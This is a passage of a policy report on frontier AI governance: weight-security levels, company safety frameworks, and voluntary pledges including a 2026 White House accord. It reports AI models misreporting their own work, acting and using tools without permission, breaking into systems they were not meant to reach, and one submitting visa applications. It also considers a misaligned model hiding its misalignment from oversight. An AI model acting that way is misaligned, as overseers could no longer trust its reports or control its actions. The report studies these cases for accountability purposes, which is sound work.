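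RAND lists the measures it estimates to be the minimum for each security level. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights on dedicated, centrally managed devices. Authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive access needs approval from more than one person. The developer monitors such access continuously, sweeps the premises for unauthorised devices, and maintains two independent layers of security.

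An inspector can check whether each of these controls exists, but a developer could have all of them and still be insecure. RAND calls its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". If a developer protects the main copy of its weights perfectly but forgets a backup, a thief could steal the backup. Some controls also lack the number that a rule would need. Several of RAND's experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

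When a control specifies a number, its effect is easy to calculate. SL4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system holding the weights. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need 23 days at one megabyte per second, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing. RAND's experts still argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

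A written policy is weak evidence of compliance, because it shows only what the developer intends. An inspector could ask for an inventory of every copy of the weights and then search the network for others. They could also pick twenty entries from the access log and ask who gave the second approval for each. A stronger test would be to have a tester try to smuggle out a dummy file the size of the weights while the inspector times the security team's response. RAND's list of measures for SL3 includes test attacks by an elite, well-funded external team with access to the system's design and code.

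If testers fail to break in, that shows only that they couldn't do it with the time and skill they had. The result also goes out of date as staff and software change. Publishing a detailed account of the test would help real attackers, so the public will probably see little more than a verdict and will have to trust whoever gave it.

Writing requirements that can be checked is much harder at the highest security level. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes protection against the strongest adversaries as one of the hardest problems in AI security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) offers draft controls for this protection as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. The draft calls for a network with no outside connections and for keeping each store of weights within a single building. It leaves open whether a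 private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each level above. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable attackers. Regulators could therefore write fairly detailed rules for the lower levels now, but no one knows enough to justify detailed rules for the higher ones.

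### The 2024 survey of experts

Weight security is one of many measures that a regulator could turn into detailed requirements. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked experts which measures would work. They compiled a list from the literature and refined it after a workshop, ending with 27 measures. They invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination, and 76 completed the survey.

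Each expert rated how far they agreed that a measure would reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

Reporting incidents and sharing security information had the most agreement from experts, at 70–91% depending on the risk. Agreement was 70–86% for pre-deployment risk assessments and 62–87% for pre-deployment third-party audits. Almost two-thirds of the experts put these audits in their top ten. One expert called advanced information security a "bare minimum", but some doubted it would help much if publicly available models were nearly as dangerous as the secret ones.

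These figures record what experts expected in August 2024, not any measured effect on incidents. A high percentage also doesn't mean that a measure would reduce a risk by much or be worth its cost. Uuk and colleagues say that agreement is not an endorsement. Every expert rated all four risks, so specialists in discrimination also judged nuclear dangers. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry, and another 29 people started the survey but didn't finish it.

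The instructions limit the results further. Participants had to imagine that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. These assumptions were reasonable for comparing the measures themselves, but they leave out most of the difficulty of enforcement. An audit that works well under those conditions may achieve little if the developer chooses the auditor and restricts what the auditor can see.

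Some of the popular measures later became requirements. The EU's code of practice of July 2025, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers risk assessment and incident reporting, and California's SB 53 also requires reports of certain incidents. Other measures were adopted in a different form. Between 51% and 78% of the experts had favoured limits on risk set by a third party, but the code asks each developer to specify its own acceptable level of risk. The code also commits signatories to independent outside evaluations, except where a model is similar in safety to an existing one or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

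European legislators had already passed the AI Act, including its duty to report serious incidents, before the experts answered the survey, so the survey should not be credited with these changes. Information security also became a duty, despite its mixed ratings. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code's requirements extend to physical security and insiders.

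### Who writes the specification

Many developers write their own specifications. In 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published safety policies, which include measures for information security. The danger is that a company will choose a level it has already reached. RAND notes that the measures at the lower levels of its 2026 framework are close to what most frontier developers may already be doing. A rule at that level would bind a careless newcomer but change little at the leading companies.

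Regulators don't sell AI products, but they usually know less about the technology than developers do. Schuett and colleagues think regulators can already specify what developers should report, and could write security requirements with help from national security agencies. Standards bodies can bring in more expertise, but reaching consensus takes time, and industry may dominate the meetings. As a safeguard, the regulator can keep the power to decide whether meeting a standard counts as obeying the law.

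Independent experts drafted the EU's code, with input from a public survey, working groups and separate workshops for developers, according to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies had good reason to care about the wording because signing the code brings less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, meaning measurable targets, and said not to expect any in the final version. This left inspectors with fewer numbers to check, though it doesn't prove that developers had the indicators removed.

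The final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) often expects developers to adopt "at least the state of the art". This standard changes with the technology without anyone having to amend the text. However, the leading developers do much of the research that defines the state of the art, so they influence how strict the requirement becomes.

Keeping developers out altogether would probably make the rules worse. Fourteen of the 32 experts RAND interviewed worked at frontier AI companies, and they knew how staff use the model weights. Requirements can be strict even when industry contributes to them. Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic for contributing to the SL5 draft, whose requirements go far beyond ordinary commercial practice.

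The draft is more lenient about who decides. The developer decides which of its models are capable enough to need SL5 protection, and its own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the buildings. A regulator turning the draft into law would have to give both decisions to someone else.

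## Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. The leading developers decide how dangerous their models are and how well to protect them under frameworks they wrote themselves. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three are based on the idea that a developer should decide what to do about a dangerous model before it has one it wants to sell.

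### How a framework works

The risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon is a good example, because every major framework covers it. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic names a dangerous capability, in this case helping people to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
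2. It sets a threshold. A model crosses this one if it can significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. A higher threshold covers novel weapons. A model crosses that one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist.
3. Staff test the model. They have to try hard to draw out what it can do, because a model that fails when a tester asks clumsily may succeed for someone more skilled.
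4. If the model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic adds safeguards. These include classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), controls on who can get exemptions, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the classifiers, and stronger protection of the weights.
5. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, decide whether the evidence is good enough to go ahead.
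6. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report. It covers the threats, the test results and the safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Crossing a threshold raises the level of protection a model needs, but does not stop its release. Most of the difficult judgements are about whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic used to specify tests and controls in advance, but found that fixed tests could miss new risks and that lists of controls were too rigid. For future models, it now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. It admits that developers may disagree widely about what a good argument looks like.

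OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. It reaches "Critical" if it could create entirely new routes to such harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

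The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". It also covers harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. The company runs tests that should give a warning before a model reaches a critical level, so staff have time to prepare.

### Who decides and who can object

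| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Internal experts, with comments from other staff | An internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal teams, which write a safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate | An internal governance body |
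| Who can object inside | Staff, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Staff, and the board, which can reverse a decision | Members of the governance bodies |
| What outsiders can do | Reviewers can publish their disagreement | Experts can advise | Governments may receive a warning about a serious unmitigated risk |

No outsider can veto a release under any of the three. Anthropic offers the most ways to object. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and staff can report a suspected breach anonymously. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to keep the company to its public mission, can demand an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewers. The board and the trust must also approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being just as risky.

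The trust may be weaker than it looks. After a close reading of the company's stock market filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. An objection from the trustees would still embarrass the company, especially if made publicly, but it would not necessarily settle the matter.

### What Anthropic changed, and why

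In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The May 2025 version still included a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

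Anthropic loosened the details of its framework before it loosened the promise itself. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed several small lapses in the framework's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and tests in one area were not designed to show the required safety margin. The company judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the numerical margin with a more general requirement, explaining that the short interval had led to rushed testing and that nobody could yet calculate the margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but a rule constrains a company less if the company can relax it after failing to meet it.

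A change in May 2025 is harder to defend. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which covers its more dangerous models, had required protection against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new version no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that criminals were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it, and that few employees would be capable of such a theft. But it weakened the standard only a week before first putting it into effect. A year earlier in Seoul, companies had promised to invest in safeguards against insiders.

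Version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed the unconditional promise. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, of which Anthropic writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

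Critics objected that the old promise had been clear and unconditional. Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023, they argued, so if it had always meant to pause only when its rivals did too, it could have written that then. They added that people who joined or defended the company because of the promise had relied on something the board could withdraw as soon as it became burdensome.

One reasonable defence of the change is that a promise a company will not keep is worse than none, because governments may rely on it and delay making laws. OpenAI had already given itself similar flexibility in 2025, by allowing for weaker safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protection. However, this defence supports being honest about the limits of self-regulation more than it supports self-regulation itself.

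An appendix to Anthropic's policy still contains some promises to delay. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate AI research, and is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong protections, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race in which some competitors lack strong protections, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case.

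Later changes strengthened some safeguards and weakened others. In April 2026 the trust gained its power over outside reviews. In July Anthropic stopped promising to share completely unredacted Risk Reports with nearly all staff and set the minimum of 200 employees instead, citing its growth and the need to protect very sensitive information.

Version 3.0 had also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals against which Anthropic grades itself. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method that could match everyone in its public reward programme combined at finding ways round its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached the goal in October, almost three months early. Public deadlines probably help safety teams compete for staff and money inside a company, but Anthropic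 itself chose this goal, ran the comparison and announced the result.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence that a framework binds the company that wrote it would be a case in which the company wanted to release a model, the framework forbade it, and the company obeyed. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 is close to such a case but differs in an important way.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. On 28 September the company announced that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had become worse in two respects, according to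 *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It was more deceptive, sometimes misleading users about what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI gave up a more capable product that was weeks or even days from launch, and Zeff called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. The decision is good evidence that internal tests can change what a company does when the people who run them have influence over executives.

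OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is weaker evidence about the Preparedness Framework. Jain described a model that was less reliable than its predecessor, whereas the framework's 2025 thresholds concern weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement. A model can be dishonest about its work without crossing any of them. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the decision, because customers don't want an agent that misreports what it has done or uses services they never approved. The company made the decision internally, and if it had lowered its bar instead, outsiders might never have known. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

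### Anthropic declares a threshold met

Anthropic's November 2026 case involved a threshold in its framework. The company worries that AI could speed up AI research so much that dangerous capabilities arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. Under its policy, a model would meet the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling in the rate of AI progress would also meet it, if automated research plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

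Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. Because gains multiply, this squares the yearly factor. If developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and their methods become 3 times as efficient, the combined yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it would be 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate, because twice the effort does not always produce twice the progress.

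The threshold is met if Anthropic observes such a doubling or expects one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traced how the company's account changed during its stock market listing. In its first filing, on 26 October, the company said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

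Counting expected acceleration makes sense because benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof might act too late. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR, which saw the unredacted August Risk Report, calculated from the report's figures that progress had already sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2.

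Anthropic also changed the definition in July, specifying that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall rate stayed constant or slowed. It reasoned that other factors might continue to offset the effect of the tools. The company declared the threshold met four months later, although a suspicious reader could see the change as a way to avoid doing so.

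The declaration did not trigger an automatic pause. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish the results. According to Zinner, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of its finding when it made its stock market filing, and did not announce it separately in its newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue over misleading filings, so securities law may have done as much as the framework to make the declaration public.

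It remains unclear whether any model now triggers the requirement for an outside review. The review is compulsory when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. But Anthropic declared the threshold met because of a trend, and had said the day before that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. On a literal reading, the threshold can be met without any model that triggers the review.

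On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models' capabilities (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No security incident had prompted the delay, which Amodei said was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

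Anthropic's delay of its next model is the most substantial step that followed the declaration, but nothing in the policy obviously required it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also facing growing criticism from the AI safety community and that its shares rose on the news. The delay shows that the company will give up some time for safety, but not that the framework would have made a less willing chief executive do the same. A more formal rule may follow, since Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by mid-January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

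### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference, publishes grades for companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index. Staff collect evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies, and a panel of outside experts awards the grades. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, and none of the seven companies got higher than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The summer 2026 edition, graded by seven experts, covered nine companies and found that companies had weakened their safety commitments.

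Such grades depend on what companies choose to reveal. A developer may score badly because it publishes little about its careful testing, or score well for a well-written policy that its managers ignore. Companies also decide whether to answer the survey and how to describe themselves in it. The institute is an advocacy group that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models. Outside graders reduce the risk of bias, but the institute still chooses the questions and the evidence. The panel of seven is also small, given how much experts disagree about AI risk.

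The finding on weaker commitments is more reliable than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing two versions of a policy. Anthropic's own log lists the longer interval between tests, the exclusion of insiders and the separation of its plans from its recommendations. It also lists additions such as Risk Reports, so whether the policy as a whole became weaker depends on how much a grader values a promise to stop compared with a promise to explain.

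### Expertise, speed and legitimacy

The case for letting developers govern themselves is that they know their models and can act quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026, a period in which most legislatures would have struggled to pass one amendment. A developer that can revise its policy this quickly can fix a badly drafted threshold, but it can just as easily remove one it finds inconvenient.

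The strongest argument for frameworks may be that they let developers try out methods before governments impose them on everyone. If legislators had written detailed rules in 2023, they might have required the test intervals and safety margins that Anthropic abandoned a year later. GovAI says company frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for state laws in California and New York, some of which now require large developers to publish a framework.

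Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that good practice spreads through a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is believable for practices that attract staff at a modest cost, but less likely to work for a long pause, which might drive away customers and investors. Amodei himself now wants legislation that covers testing, auditing and the pace of development.

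None of these arguments explains why a few executives should decide how much risk everyone else bears. Tony Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses political theory to set out what is missing. On this view, authority is legitimate if the people subject to it receive reasons they could reasonably accept. Accountability requires that someone can observe the conduct, demand a justification before a competent body, and impose consequences. People also need a practical way to challenge decisions that affect them, because without one they depend on someone else's discretion, even if that person treats them kindly.

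By these tests, Anthropic's policy does best on observation and justification. Anthropic publishes its reasons in Risk Reports, and outside reviewers can dispute them. But nobody outside the company can impose consequences under the policy, and members of the public who think the risk is too high have no procedure for challenging it. The trustees come closest to representing the public, although the public did not choose them.

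Rost compared six arrangements, from software used in criminal sentencing to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Legitimacy and people's ability to challenge decisions were strained more consistently than the ability to correct a system or withstand shocks. Rost made all the ratings alone and presents the pattern as a hypothesis. The voluntary commitments combine the most capable AI with the weakest institutions in the sample, so the comparison can't separate the effects of AI capability from those of weak institutions.

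Rost is also concerned that a highly capable AI system may take part in its own oversight, so that publishing more information no longer solves the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August already includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of whether its models might be misaligned. Claude may well catch mistakes that people miss, but a model that was hiding its misalignment would be a poor reviewer of that question.

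Defenders can reply that a framework with imperfect legitimacy is better than none, and that governments without technical knowledge would make worse decisions. Both points may be true, but they justify using frameworks to supplement public authority, not to replace it. Anthropic expresses much the same view in its policy, writing that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers, deciding which of them must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate.

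## Voluntary pledges to governments and how well companies kept them

A company's leaders can rewrite its safety framework at any time, but a promise to a government is harder to withdraw quietly, because officials have announced it and may remember it when they write laws or award contracts. Since 2023, the largest developers have taken part in four main schemes that involve such promises.

| Scheme | Who takes part | Who monitors it | Stated penalty for a breach |
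|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | 16 companies by July 2024 | Nobody | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | 16 companies at the summit | Nobody, though each company must publish its own framework | None |
| Reporting on the G7's Hiroshima code (from 2025) | Any organisation that fills in the questionnaire | The OECD publishes the answers but does not judge them | None |
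| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (2026) | 6 companies | A federal working group, plus each company's own auditor and board | None |

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They all made essentially the same eight promises, which were to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

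The July promises covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they did not apply if a company released a weaker model. The September promises covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive attempt to find out whether the companies had kept their promises. The three-page White House document did not specify what would count as keeping a promise, so the researchers turned each of 30 excerpts from it into a yes-or-no question, or indicator. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

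Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, which made 480 pairs. They used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, which they found by hand and with an AI search tool. Two researchers scored every pair separately and had to support each score with a source and a quotation. The two agreed on 363 pairs, or 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so 76% leaves considerable doubt about what the promises meant. The team attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments.

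The average company scored 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Scores for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images, and help people identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | 64% |
| Give priority to research on societal risks | 55% |
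| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models for dangers, with outside help | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |

The top figure is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. The paper gives two figures for weights, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data analysis company that gets zero in one place and full marks in another. According to the text, eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, which fits only the lower figure.

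A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence. A company might guard its weights very well and publish nothing about it to avoid helping thieves. Only the commitment on public reporting, one of the eight, required companies to tell the public anything, so the scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. Secrecy can't explain all the zeros, though. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to earn two of the three points for weight security. Eight companies also scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, though a company that offers such rewards has every reason to advertise them.

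A point does not prove good conduct either. Meta received one for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers sometimes disagreed with companies' descriptions of their own compliance. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but did not say whether the programme covered its AI systems.

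The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, had the six highest scores, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other companies. The first companies to sign also scored higher than those that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already closer to the early signatories' ordinary business. If so, the pledge did little to raise their scores. The study has no measurement from before July 2023, so it can't separate what companies did because of the pledge from what they would have done anyway. For instance, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but doing so also helps them sell the models.

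The paper makes three recommendations for future pledges. They should be precise, with a specific goal and a description of the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They should be targeted at particular companies or a particular part of the industry, since it makes little sense to ask a firm that trains few models to guard its weights. They should also allow public verification, for example through a report six months later on what the company has done about each promise. Wang and colleagues commend as a model Anthropic's web page matching its actions to its commitments, but add that the page does not prove compliance.

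### The Seoul deadline

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine had already signed the White House pledges: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu from China, and xAI from the United States.

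Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. This promise went much further than anything in the 2023 commitments. The deadline and the requirement to publish also meant that anyone could check whether a company had released its framework on time.

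Many but not all companies met the deadline. In 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies. These included Nvidia, which was not among the original 16, so at least five of the 16 had no policy that METR counted. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and did not finish it until August.

The deadline probably prompted some companies to act, since Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the summit. The pledge deserves less credit for the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which were all published by the end of May 2024.

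It is much easier to check whether a company published a framework than whether it kept its promise not to deploy a model that is too dangerous, because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. When Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, a critic could have called this a breach of the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic could have replied that it still had thresholds and still explained its decisions. Nobody is responsible under the commitments for settling such a dispute.

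### Reporting to the OECD

Developers can answer an OECD questionnaire on the G7's Hiroshima code, which no company signed as companies signed the White House pledges. The questionnaire covers subjects such as how a developer identifies risks, secures its models and marks AI-generated content. The OECD opened it in February 2025 and published the first answers, from about 20 organisations, in April.

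Of the four schemes, this comes closest to the regular public report that Wang and colleagues recommend. Participating companies all answer the same questions, so readers can compare them directly and notice evasive answers. But nobody checks the answers, and a company that dislikes a question can answer it vaguely or decline to take part.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models got into computer systems they were not supposed to reach. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reported such incidents. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although both had signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted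 the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch at which the signatories agreed to it. No Chinese or European developer signed the accord.

The text came largely from the industry. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea at a state dinner and circulated a draft, according to Stan. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support for it.

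Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the accord asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways.
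2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Banks use a similar arrangement, in which both the people who run a control and others judge it. The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly to agree on standards.

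The original accord had no dates. On 3 December the six companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
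| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim) |

The companies must also draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The board review is the weakest commitment, because the companies only "will aim to" hold it by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of the deadlines had arrived by 5 December, so compliance could not yet be judged.

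Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force. He and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run the working group on the accord, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Another member is building a system through which developers should warn the government early about breaches and hacks. In October the task force's leaders told companies that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

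The leaders did not say what they would do to a company that ignored them, and the accord sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the task force, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*, and could be a source of real pressure. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company would take a legal risk if it falsely advertised its compliance, but probably not if it openly missed a deadline.

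### The accord against the three recommendations

The accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments, especially now that it has dates. Whether a company has an external auditor on 31 December is a yes-or-no question, whereas nobody could say when a company had done enough to "protect children". But the deadlines mostly require only that certain people and documents be in place. A company could meet the auditor deadline by hiring a small consultancy on 30 December, even if the consultancy only interviewed six employees about one model and its report wasn't due until the following autumn. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan points out, and the companies set the "minimum internal standards" themselves.

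The accord is also better targeted. It addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, as most of its signatories plainly do, whereas the 2023 commitments covered a much more mixed group, including Palantir and Salesforce. The accord fits Nvidia less well. Nvidia publishes models, but its main business is selling chips, which give it far more influence on AI development and which the accord doesn't mention. The other weakness is the absence of Amazon and Microsoft, which develop models and rent out much of the computing power that other developers use.

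The accord gives the public little way to verify that companies are keeping their commitments. The internal team and the auditor report to a committee of the company's board, and nothing in the four commitments obliges the board to publish what it learns. The public will probably see the roadmaps, and perhaps the name of the auditor. Government officials may see more through the incident reporting system, but this does not let outsiders check. A separate scheme for government review of models, which developers agreed to in August, is even less open because the administration has not published its text, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The companies could fix much of this with little effort by publishing a summary of each audit with the sensitive details removed.

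### Whether pledges lead to law or delay it

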